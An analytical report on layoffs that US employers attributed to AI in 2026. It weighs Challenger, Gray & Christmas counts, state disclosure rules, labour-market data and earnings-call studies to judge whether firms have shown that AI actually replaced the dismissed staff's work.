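# AI adoption by imitation, and layoffs attributed to automation that firms have not demonstrated

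## What would show that AI had replaced the work of dismissed staff?

On 26 February 2026 Block, the American company that owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. In a letter to shareholders attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI tools. He said they had changed how to run a company and that a much smaller team could now "do more and do it better".

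Such announcements became common in 2026. The technology behind them is mostly generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, and "agents" built on it, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Firms use it to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. From January to November 2026, US employers named AI as a reason for more than 140,000 job cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) takes this count from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs.

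An AI-attributed cut is a job cut for which the employer publicly names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. Few firms publish measurements when they make this claim, so an outsider has to start by working out which of four quite different things the firm means by "because of AI."

### Four kinds of cut

A *demonstrated* cut is one that a firm makes after it has measured a working AI system doing the work of the people it dismisses. For example, an insurer might run an AI claims system beside its clerks for six months, find that it settles simple claims as accurately as they do, and then cut the posts that handled those claims. Salesforce, which sells business software, comes close to this. It cut 4,000 customer support positions in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the market research firm Forrester, believes AI is already hitting customer service jobs, and a Financial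 Times article reprinted in The Irish Times (2026) gives the Salesforce cut as an example. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economics paper, cites a news report in which Salesforce's chief executive explained the cut by saying "because I need less heads". Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a maker of servers and networks, is another candidate. It put AI agents to work in its finance department, and according to Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* those agents were already displacing workers when the company defended a plan to eliminate 2,500 jobs. Both are claims of a demonstrated cut, and confirming them would take measurements of the work, not just a chief executive's word.

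In an *anticipatory* cut, the firm dismisses people now because it expects AI to do their work later. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, set out this reasoning in a June 2025 memo, in which he expected the corporate workforce to shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company". Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October and 16,000 more in January 2026. The example is ambiguous, however. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) reports that after the first round Jassy attributed the cuts to "culture" and to the layers added during years of rapid growth.

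In a *financing* cut, the firm dismisses staff to free money for AI, which need not do any of the work they did. When the Australian software company Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs in March 2026, a tenth of its workforce, its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff in a memo that the purpose was to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" (Atlassian, 2026). The design software company Autodesk gave a similar reason for cutting 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said that whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced (CBS News, 2026).

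A *pretextual* cut has another cause, such as weak demand or earlier over-hiring, but the employer blames AI. For example, a retailer might double its head office staff during a boom, then cut jobs when sales fall and tell investors that AI had made the extra people unnecessary. Confirmed cases at named companies are hard to find, since the company would have to admit the pretext. Anonymous surveys provide slightly better evidence. In one by the résumé site Resume.org, summarised by People Managing People, 17% of companies reported blaming AI for layoffs caused by financial constraints, and another 42% reported doing so "somewhat". This evidence is still thin, because "somewhat" could mean almost anything and the hiring managers who answered may not know why the board ordered a cut.

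One announcement can mix several of these. Besides the line about self-funding, Cannon-Brookes told Atlassian's staff that AI does change "the number of roles required in certain areas", as UC Today reports, which is a claim that AI has replaced work or will replace it. Atlassian's shares had also lost more than half their value since January, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026), which would have pressed any management to save money. Nobody outside the company can work out how the 1,600 jobs divide among these causes, and possibly nobody inside it can either. Layoff counts also combine different causes. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for June, Andy Challenger described technology firms as both automating roles and moving budgets toward new capabilities, and the firm counts both under "AI".

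### Two meanings of "AI washing"

Critics often call doubtful claims about AI "AI washing", a phrase with two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, a seller overstates AI's role in what it sells, for instance by advertising a service as automatic when people perform it by hand. In the second, an employer overstates AI's role in causing layoffs, which it can do whether or not it exaggerates the AI in its products.

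Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that some firms engage in AI washing, blaming AI for "layoffs that they would otherwise do", and that AI is also displacing some jobs of different kinds. He did not know the proportions (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). Altman sells AI, so his concession that some firms exaggerate its effect on jobs is more credible than his assurance that some of the displacement is real. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, told the magazine that published Rogelberg's article that firms lose margin and revenue by handling cautious consumers and geopolitical tension badly, then pass off the loss as an effect of AI.

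Forrester's broader definition of AI washing, as Zillman gives it, includes layoffs that firms make in premature anticipation of gains from AI as well as those they make for unrelated reasons. The difference affects estimates of how common it is. A company that says openly "we expect these systems to do this work by next year, so we are cutting now" may be rash, but it overstates what AI has done only if it describes the expected gain as one it already has.

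### What the proof consists of

Altman's phrase "would otherwise do" requires a comparison with what would have happened if the firm had no AI, which is the hardest part of the test. Three simpler facts come first, and the Block announcement is a convenient case for checking them.

The firm must have been using the system before it cut staff. Block meets this test reasonably well. In Block's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Dorsey dated the start of work on Goose, the company's own AI tool, to early 2024, two years before the layoffs. But staff may have started using the tool later than that, and in the February letter he credited the smaller team's abilities to "the tools we're building", so it is unclear how much of the capability existed when the layoffs happened.

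The firm must also be able to name the tasks that the system took over, and these must be tasks that the dismissed people did. A coding assistant that speeds up engineers does not explain closing a sales office. Dorsey named no such tasks in the February letter. A California law passed in September 2026 will require something similar from July 2027. An employer whose automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" must state in its notice which job functions the technology will automate, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. Because the notice covers future automation, an employer could comply even if it cut the jobs in anticipation, and the law does not require evidence that a machine performs the tasks.

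The evidence should also compare output and quality before and after the layoffs. Quality matters because a system can close more customer queries by handling them badly. The same customers then write again, and their repeat queries add to the count. Company-wide financial figures are a poor substitute for these measures. Block reported that gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was 24% higher than a year earlier, but that was before it cut staff, and over the same period the volume of loans from its Cash App Borrow service grew by 223%. Lending more money can raise gross profit with no change in how much work each employee does.

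The last piece of evidence is a comparison with what would have happened without AI. A firm can make this comparison most cleanly by giving the system to some teams and not to others. Suppose a support team with an AI system resolves 20% more queries per hour than it did a year ago, and a similar team without one resolves 12% more because the company has simplified its refund rules. The system then accounts for roughly 8 points of the 20, and a firm that looked only at the first team would credit AI with more than twice what it had contributed.

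Block's case is weaker for job cuts because some of the layoffs might have happened without AI. *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the company had been restructuring since 2024, with rolling job eliminations, while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before Block announced the cuts, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of its staff, about 1,000 people, might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. If all of them would have gone anyway, AI could explain at most about 3,000 of the 4,000 cuts. This bound is rough because the reviews may themselves have reflected plans for AI, and some of the staff at risk might have kept their jobs.

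Headcount alone cannot show whether AI has replaced the work of dismissed staff. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of large listed American companies, notes that a firm may cut roles exposed to automation while hiring for new AI-related ones, so a more reliable judgement needs data on job postings and on people's moves between jobs. Such data would also show whether a firm had dismissed people and then advertised the same posts again.

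### Why output per worker can mislead

Firms that give a figure tend to use some version of labour productivity, which is output divided by labour input. Firms can measure that input in workers or in hours, and the choice can determine whether productivity appears to have risen.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week and together produce 100,000 units a week. The firm adopts AI and dismisses 10% of them, and output falls by 4%, to 96,000 units. Output per worker rises by 6.7%, from 100 units to about 106.7, so an executive could truthfully report that productivity rose by 6.7% after the firm adopted AI. But if the remaining 900 now work 6.7% longer, about 42 hours and 40 minutes a week, total hours have also fallen by 4%, from 40,000 to 38,400, and output per hour is still 2.5 units. The longer hours account for the whole rise in output per worker, so the rise doesn't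 show that AI replaced any of the dismissed employees' work.

Output per employee can also rise this much without longer hours. The firm might bring in 60 contractors at 40 hours a week, who supply the same 2,400 extra hours without appearing on the payroll. Or it might have dismissed its least productive people. If the 100 who left had each been making 40 units a week, the other 900 were already averaging 106.7, so the firm's average rises as soon as the 100 are gone.

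| Situation | Employees | Weekly output | Output per employee | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 2.50 |
| Remaining staff work 6.7% longer | 900 | 96,000 | 106.7 | 2.50 |
| 60 contractors fill in | 900 | 96,000 | 106.7 | 2.50 |
| The least productive tenth has left | 900 | 96,000 | 106.7 | 2.67 |

In the bottom row, even output per hour improves without any AI. To rule out this explanation, the firm has to compare the same people, or at least people doing the same work, before and after the layoffs.

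### Earnings calls and share prices

Much of what the public knows about companies' reasons for layoffs comes from earnings calls, the usually quarterly calls on which a listed company's executives discuss results with analysts. Block held one on the day it announced its cuts. In its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), the company warned that actual results could differ materially from its expectations and listed the workforce reduction among the risks. Executives choose what to present, so the calls are good evidence of what a company wants investors to believe but weaker evidence of what its software does.

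A share's price partly follows the whole market, so the usual correction is to calculate the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return that market movements alone would predict. If a share rises 3% on a day when the market's movement predicts 1%, the abnormal return is 2%. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened on the morning after it announced layoffs. But the company had published its quarterly results in the same letter, and subtracting the market's movement does not separate investors' reaction to the layoffs from their reaction to the profits.

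### When the proof is missing

No public record meets this standard for Block, but Dorsey's claim could still be true. A firm may keep good measurements private because they would help competitors or because a dismissed employee could use them in court. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in a Financial Times article reprinted by The Irish Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that the firms announcing these cuts are automating much work. He thinks firms make many of the announcements to impress investors. He may well be right, but the evidence would also be missing if firms were automating work without disclosing it.

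Since March 2025, New York's Department of Labor has asked employers filing notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, to name the technology. After about a year, more than 160 companies had filed and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, Giella reported in the National Law Review (2026). She observes that either AI was not behind the layoffs or employers were not reporting it accurately, so the filings are weak evidence that AI played no part. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer she interviewed, says the checkbox will mean little until employers have clear guidance on what counts.

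Official wording can also mislead in the other direction. In the layoff section of its Form 8-K, Block did not mention AI and said only that it wanted to align its structure with its "operating model and strategic priorities". The letter with Dorsey's explanation was an attachment that the company "furnished" rather than filed, which carries less legal liability. These facts are weak evidence of pretext, because listed companies routinely furnish their earnings material and often use vague language about structure in such filings, whatever the cause of a layoff. A change in an executive's own account is more telling. Jassy's changed, and Dorsey's may have by December 2026, when Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that he attributed the cut to a slow chain of command.

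Anyone who calls a cut pretextual also has to show that another cause was at work, such as falling orders or a hiring spree that the firm was already reversing. A cut is still anticipatory if the expectation behind it comes true. For example, a company might close 500 support posts in March because it trusts a system it has not yet tested, then find in November that the system answers those customers as well as the staff did. The company guessed correctly, but the cut was anticipatory because it did not know in March how well the system would perform.

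## How many job cuts do employers attribute to AI?

US employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. Both figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and the newer one appears in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a short article on a Chinese financial news site. The figures reflect only the reasons that employers give.

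### How Challenger builds the count

Every month the firm totals the job cuts US employers have announced, in a series that goes back to 1989. The futures exchange operator CME Group (2025) says the count draws on mass layoff data from state labour departments.

The firm then assigns each cut a reason, such as market conditions, a closing, a lost contract or restructuring. It added AI to the list in 2023. The job counts in its table of reasons add up exactly to the month's total, so each job has only one reason. Atlassian gave its staff several reasons for cutting 1,600 jobs, and anyone counting this way has to put all 1,600 under one reason or guess at a split.

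Two cases from July show how Challenger, Gray & Christmas decides whether to attribute job cuts to AI. Visa, the payments company, said it would cut 7% of its staff to become more efficient and expected AI to change how its employees work. The firm's *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) counted those cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises its AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so the firm classified the cuts as "Technological Update (possibly AI)", the label it uses when an employer blames new technology and only alludes to AI.

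The firm counts the Visa cuts, although Visa was describing what AI would do in the future. It does not count the Montefiore cuts, although software was already in place and the union had named the jobs the software took over. Montefiore may well be the stronger case of a demonstrated cut. The firm applies its rule consistently, but the rule depends on how plainly an employer talks about AI.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' AI total doesn't include every cut at a company whose chief executive talks about AI. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January 2026, but the AI total for that month was 7,624, so Amazon's cuts must be counted elsewhere in the table. The firm's *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, its chief revenue officer, as saying that Amazon's cuts appeared to be due more to over-hiring and removing layers of management than to AI.

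### The figures for 2026

The table gives each month's total job cuts and the part that employers attributed to AI. Entries marked "about" are estimates calculated from the firm's running totals and rounded percentages.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 5,000 | about 10% |
| March | 60,620 | about 15,000 | 25% |
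| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | about 7,400 | about 8% |
| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | about 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers attributed more job cuts to AI than to any other reason in every month from March to July. The 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May were the most that Challenger, Gray & Christmas had recorded for AI in any month. From August to October, employers attributed fewer than 9,000 cuts to AI, about 6% of the cuts they announced. In November they attributed more than 16 times as many cuts to AI as in October, but they attributed even more, a third of the total, to market and economic conditions.

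CFi.CN reports the November figure second-hand, but it fits earlier tables from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) put AI-attributed cuts since 2023 at 71,825. Adding 142,393 gives 214,218, the cumulative total in the CFi.CN article. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) agrees with the November figure, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a reprint from The Hill, gives the same 28% share.

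### A smaller total makes the share look bigger

Employers attributed 54,694 job cuts to AI between January and November 2025, which was 4.7% of all cuts. In the same months of 2026, the number was 2.6 times as high and the share was 4.4 times as high. The share rose faster because total cuts fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510.

Most of that fall is unrelated to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 293,753 of 2025's cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's federal cost-cutting programme. In 2026 announced government cuts fell by 92%, to 23,794, which accounts for roughly 60% of the drop in the total. The firm also reported that cuts in retail and in warehousing each fell by 77%, which accounts for most of the rest.

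If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the same 142,393 AI-attributed cuts would have been about 12% of the total instead of 21%. Leaving government out of both years also corrects for the federal layoffs. Assuming that employers attributed hardly any government cuts to AI, the AI share of the remaining cuts rose from about 6% to about 21%. So employers did cite AI much more often, but the shrinking total exaggerated the change.

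A comparison with 2024 avoids the DOGE year, and it is harder to reconcile with reading the count as a measure of jobs lost to AI. Employers announced 722,566 cuts from January to November 2024, about 30,000 more than in the same months of 2026. They attributed fewer than 17,000 cuts to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined. AI-attributed cuts therefore grew by at least 125,000 between 2024 and 2026, while cuts for all other reasons fell by at least 155,000.

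The other reasons may have eased, or some firms may have attributed to AI cuts that they would have called restructuring or cost-cutting two years earlier, and the totals would look the same either way.

### From "new technology" to "AI"

The firm's tables suggest that some relabelling took place. In 2025 it filed 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". From January to July 2026 it filed only 12 there, all of them the Montefiore nurses, and attributed 112,713 cuts to AI outright. It also listed 1,353 under technological updates through automation, a row that does not appear in its 2025 table.

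Employers attributed an average of about 4,600 announced job cuts a month to "AI" in 2025 and about 16,100 a month in the first seven months of 2026, a 3.5-fold increase. Including the neighbouring technology categories gives a steadier comparison, with cuts rising from about 6,300 a month to about 16,300, a 2.6-fold increase. Some of the increase in the "AI" figure therefore probably comes from employers who once said "new technology" and now say "AI", although some of them may have changed their technology too.

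Andy Challenger described the same shift in the July report, saying company messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing" AI. He said naming AI can win over investors but put off current and prospective employees. As regulation takes shape, he expects companies to word their announcements more carefully, which will make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. If he is right, the number of job cuts attributed to AI could fall in 2027 even if firms do nothing differently.

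In the Resume.org survey of hiring managers, 59% said they stressed AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people receive that explanation better than financial trouble. That figure seems to combine the 17% who agreed fully with the 42% who agreed only in part. Managers can also stress AI's role in cuts without inventing it. A manager whose firm cut three jobs because of software and seven because of falling sales could truthfully answer yes.

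A bigger problem is that such surveys use commercial online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, usually for small rewards, and describe their own job titles. The usual margin of error assumes a random sample, which these panels are not. A site that sells help with résumés also gains publicity from a striking result about layoffs. The survey is reasonable evidence that some managers see an advantage in blaming AI, but it can't support an estimate of how many of the 142,393 cuts used AI as a pretext.

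### How one announcement can make a month

Employers attributed 20,021 job cuts to AI in February and March combined. AI's 25% share of March's cuts comes to about 15,000, which leaves about 5,000 for February. Block announced more than 4,000 cuts in a letter to shareholders on 26 February. If these were counted as AI-attributed, as they presumably were, they made up at least three-quarters of that month's figure.

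One company may also account for much of January's AI total. The chemical industry announced 4,701 cuts that month, mostly in one plan from Dow, which cited a shift towards AI and automation. If Dow's whole plan counts as AI, it could make up as much as three-fifths of the 7,624 cuts attributed to AI in January. The 2025 cuts were also concentrated in October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) attributed 31,039 cuts to AI that month, 57% of the year's total, compared with 142 in December.

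The increase from October to November 2026 probably has the same explanation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble, which makes Tide and Pampers, said that month that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026.

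The firm seems to have counted between 13,000 and 15,000 job cuts for Procter & Gamble, all in November, judging by that month's increases in consumer products and in Ohio. Consumer products companies had averaged about 3,400 cuts a month from January to October, and their November total was about 13,400 higher. Ohio had averaged about 1,200 a month up to July, and its November total was about 14,600 higher.

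Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, a record for the industry and about 4,900 above their monthly average for the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that Andy Challenger singled out the insurer Allstate alongside Procter & Gamble. If Allstate made most of the insurers' above-average cuts, the two companies could account for about 18,000 of November's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts. AI-related cuts have spread beyond technology companies, as commentary on that month's report stressed, but they may have spread to very few companies so far.

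### Counting a plan that runs to 2030

According to the firm's note on method, employers announce some reductions as a range or over several years, and the firm "records the announced figure". So it counts all the cuts in a four-year plan in the month the employer announces the plan.

If the Procter & Gamble entry was 14,000 jobs, spreading it evenly over the 49 months from December 2026 to the end of 2030 would give about 290 a month. Counting only one month's worth in November would cut that month's AI figure to about 7,300 and its share of all cuts from 28% to about 12%. That is still well above October's share, but it would not be a sixteenfold jump.

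A note about recording "the announced figure" also leaves unclear which end of the 20% to 30% range the firm uses. If 14,000 jobs represents the 30% end, the 20% end would be about 9,300. The difference of nearly 5,000 jobs is larger than Block's entire layoff.

Some of these jobs may never result in a layoff. CME Group warns that the count does not distinguish near-term cuts from long-term ones, or dismissals from attrition, where a company leaves a post empty when someone resigns or retires. A large manufacturer can lose a good part of its workforce that way over four years. Much of a plan like this is also anticipatory, since the company cannot yet have measured a system doing work that it intends to automate in 2029.

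The firm's figure also has omissions that lower it. An employer announces no job cut when it stops hiring junior staff because software does their work, or when it quietly lets contracts lapse. Smaller firms often let a few people go without announcing it. The figure could therefore overstate how many people employers citing AI have actually dismissed and still understate how much work AI has taken over.

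### What employers tell regulators

New York's mass layoff notices, known as WARN notices after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, include a question about automation. In the question's first year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed its layoffs to technology.

The firm's table of states lists 109,030 announced cuts for New York in 2025. At that year's national share of 4.5%, employers would have attributed about 5,000 of them to AI. This estimate is crude because the firm sometimes assigns a cut to the state where a company has its headquarters, and many of those jobs will have been elsewhere. A mass layoff notice also covers only jobs at the site concerned. Even so, New York's question covers automation of any kind, which is broader than the firm's AI category, and an answer of zero is hard to reconcile with what employers were telling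 the press.

Much of the gap probably arises because public announcements and state forms have different audiences. An announcement that credits AI may please investors and commits the company to very little. Ticking the AI box on a state form invites questions about which system did what, and gives dismissed employees and their unions something to cite. Companies therefore have reason to overstate AI's role in public and understate it on the form. The true number is probably between the two counts, but they are too far apart for that to be much help.

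In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act to try to fill the gap. As introduced, it would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off substantially because AI had replaced or automated their work. They would also have to report how many people they had hired because of AI, how many they were retraining, and how many jobs they had decided not to fill. The last figure is the most valuable because counts of announcements miss it. But the word "substantially" leaves employers as much discretion as New York's box does, and they could report all these numbers without measuring whether the AI worked.

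### Checks against the wider labour market

Economists have also set aside what employers say and looked for the effects that large-scale replacement should have. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, said of claims that AI is replacing workers en masse, "We are not seeing that in the labor data" (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, Human Resources Director, October 2026).

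The forecasting company Oxford Economics reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 from productivity data. If firms were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, but Oxford Economics found no clear sign of that. It suspected that some firms were presenting layoffs as good news about technology when the real cause was less flattering, such as past over-hiring.

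In an October 2025 study, the Yale Budget Lab measured how far the mix of jobs that Americans do had shifted since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It calculated the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix, then made the same calculation for the years in which computers and the internet spread through workplaces. The mix had changed only slightly faster than it did in the internet years, and part of that change had begun before ChatGPT. The Lab found no discernible disruption across the labour market as a whole.

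Both studies use data from 2025 or earlier. Employers made most of the cuts they attributed to AI after that, and AI systems became much more capable during 2026, so it isn't possible to determine from either study what happened in the spring of that year.

A more basic difficulty is that the cuts are too few to show up in national productivity figures. The 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 are about 0.03% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. If AI had taken over all that work with no loss of output, national productivity would have risen by about 0.03%, which is too little to detect. Even the 2026 figure is small next to the ordinary turnover of American jobs. In the week when the firm reported November's 71% rise in announced cuts, there were 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefit. That was the lowest number since 1969, but it was still more than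 all the cuts employers had attributed to AI in the previous eleven months.

So national data are good evidence against the claim that AI has already replaced millions of workers. But they are nearly useless for judging whether the 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI are genuine, because figures such as the unemployment rate, which was 4.1% in October 2026, would look much the same whether firms had demonstrated the automation behind all of those cuts or none of them. Judging that requires evidence from inside the firms.

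## What do companies tell investors about AI and productivity?

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis searched transcripts of earnings calls for discussion of productivity. They found that when executives linked AI to productivity, they nearly always meant gains they expected later. If AI were already doing the work of dismissed staff, executives would have good reason to tell investors about it.

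### How the St. Louis Fed read the calls

In the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (31 July 2026), Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan analysed about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed US firms, covering 2000 to 2025. They first extracted every sentence containing words such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences on either side. The search was deliberately broad, so it also caught remarks about a "productive meeting".

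They then gave each sentence, along with the sentences around it, to Qwen3-3B, a small open language model. The model discarded sentences unrelated to a firm's productivity and labelled the rest by whether they mentioned AI, which way the firm said its productivity was moving, if at all, and whether the speaker was referring to the past, present or future.

This produced 910,955 tagged sentences, fewer than two per call. Almost none mentioned AI before the release of ChatGPT. AI's share rose quickly in 2023, levelled off in 2024 and then climbed to about 15% by the end of 2025. If calls at that point had the average number of tagged sentences for the whole period, there would be one sentence about AI and productivity for every three or four calls. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because executives talk about productivity more than they did before the pandemic.

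About 95% of the AI-related sentences referred to future gains rather than past or current ones, compared with roughly three quarters of the others. The AI-related sentences were also more likely to describe productivity as rising (95%, compared with 75% of the others).

In 2023, executives' most common two-word phrase about AI was "generative AI". From 2025, "using AI" and "AI tools" became more frequent. The share of sentences about the future was much the same in 2025 as in 2023, so the new wording may not mean that companies had moved from talking about AI to working with it.

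### Could the tags be wrong?

A small model makes mistakes, and the St. Louis Fed's article reports no check of the tags against human readers. Tense is probably the hardest thing to tag. For example, "We are rolling out AI tools to make our engineers more productive" describes a current action and a hoped-for gain, so two careful people could tag it differently.

The mistakes would have to be very lopsided to overturn the result, though. Suppose executives really talked about the future in about 75% of both AI sentences and other productivity sentences. Then 25 of every 100 AI sentences would describe past or present gains. The model tagged only 5 that way, so it would have had to mislabel 20 of the 25 while tagging the other productivity sentences correctly. That could happen if the model tags almost any mention of AI as talk about the future, which checking a few hundred sentences by hand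 would reveal.

Executives are also optimistic on earnings calls whatever the subject. Sentences that mention AI are 20 points more positive than those that don't, but much of that difference is probably because they are more often about the future, and hardly any executive forecasts falling productivity. Executives also choose their topics, and a firm whose AI trial failed is more likely to leave it out of the call than to tell analysts that AI made its staff slower.

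Companies that sell AI often talk about their customers' productivity gains, and the model may not always have separated these from the companies' own. Such errors would inflate AI's 15% share.

The main limitation is that the data end in 2025, before most of the layoffs attributed to AI, so executives may since have begun to describe more gains as already happening.

Firms with a positive tone about AI had substantially higher investment growth by 2025 than other listed firms, according to work by Kalyani and Huiyu Li cited by the St. Louis Fed. The largest technology companies, which were building AI infrastructure, accounted for much of the recent growth in spending. But investment is a cost and doesn't show that AI has raised productivity. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, wrote in August that companies were not seeing the productivity gains they expected.

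### Few firms give a number

Analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs have also been reading the earnings calls of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large listed American companies. They apply a stricter test by checking whether a company puts a figure on what AI has done, and their counts run into 2026.

Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that AI accounted for just above 15% of the layoffs discussed on earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs*). That is well above the 4.7% of job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed to AI between January and November 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because Goldman's leaves out federal layoffs and smaller employers and covers a single quarter in which AI-attributed cuts were unusually high. Even so, most of the layoffs that executives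 discussed with investors were not attributed to AI.

Walker's next report covered the fourth quarter of 2025. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, a record 70% of S&P 500 management teams discussed AI, and 54% discussed it in terms of productivity and efficiency. Only 10% of all the teams quantified AI's effect on a specific use, such as customer support, and 1% quantified its effect on earnings.

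Companies that gave a figure for productivity on specific tasks reported a median gain of around 30%, mostly in customer support and software development. This is good evidence that some firms are getting real gains, but it is a poor guide to the typical firm, because companies choose whether to publish a figure and one that measured a 3% gain has little reason to.

The figures also measure different things. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls*, a digest of company statements up to March 2026, lists several:

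- Meta's finance chief said that output per engineer had risen by 30%, without disclosing how the company measured output.
- Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than 30% of the company's new code.
- The food company General Mills said that AI models checking more than 5,000 shipments a day had saved it over $20 million since its 2024 financial year.

Google's figure measures how much the company uses AI. It doesn't show whether the company needs fewer engineers, who may use the time they save to review AI-generated code or to produce more of it. The General Mills figure is a measured saving, but it comes from moving goods more cheaply and is little evidence of an effect on jobs.

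Investing.com's *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 11% of S&P 500 companies gave a figure for AI's effect on a specific use and 2% gave one for its effect on earnings. The earnings share was unchanged from the first quarter. US employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of the year, and over roughly the same period the number of S&P 500 companies that gave investors a figure for a specific use rose by about five.

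Goldman's strategists also compared earnings growth at companies that quantified AI productivity gains with growth at other companies. Median growth was 17% for the first group and 14% for the second, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings*, which misreports the 11% as a share of the 2%. The strategists called the difference small and statistically insignificant. Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because fast-growing companies can better afford to adopt AI and measure its effects.

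Companies may be silent about AI's effect on earnings partly because they spend little on it. Goldman's strategists estimated the cost of running AI models at under 0.5% of S&P 500 revenues. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend less than $50 million a year. If it got twice that back, the net gain could easily be hidden by ordinary changes in sales and costs.

Low spending on AI also makes widespread replacement of staff less likely. Goldman cites an index from Ramp, a corporate card provider, in which the median company spent $12 per employee on AI in July 2026, up from $5 in January. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 employees would pay $12,000 a month, roughly the cost of one or two office workers. AI has become very cheap, so a small amount of spending can buy a lot of work, and the index may miss some spending. But companies in the top tenth spent $650 per employee,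 more than 50 times the median, and layoffs that firms can show resulted from AI are more likely to be found among them.

The results for the third quarter of 2026 look similar, although the evidence comes from examples rather than a count. According to EconoTimes' *Companies Report AI Gains, but Most Do Not Quantify the Payoff* (2026), the Spanish bank Santander said AI had generated €194 million in "business value" in the first nine months of the year. This total combined extra revenue, lower expenses and smaller provisions for bad loans. The bank did not break it down or explain the calculation, so readers could not tell from the figure whether AI had replaced any staff.

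The chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis told CNBC that AI had made a tangible difference to its profits, but the company's results did not quantify AI's contribution. The chief executive of the brewer Carlsberg told CNBC that AI had not yet delivered meaningful gains across the company. Such admissions are rare, and his is more informative than another optimistic forecast because he gains nothing by making it.

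### How chief executives changed their wording

In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) begins its review of how executives have talked about AI and jobs with this claim, followed by Salesforce's 2025 cut in support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

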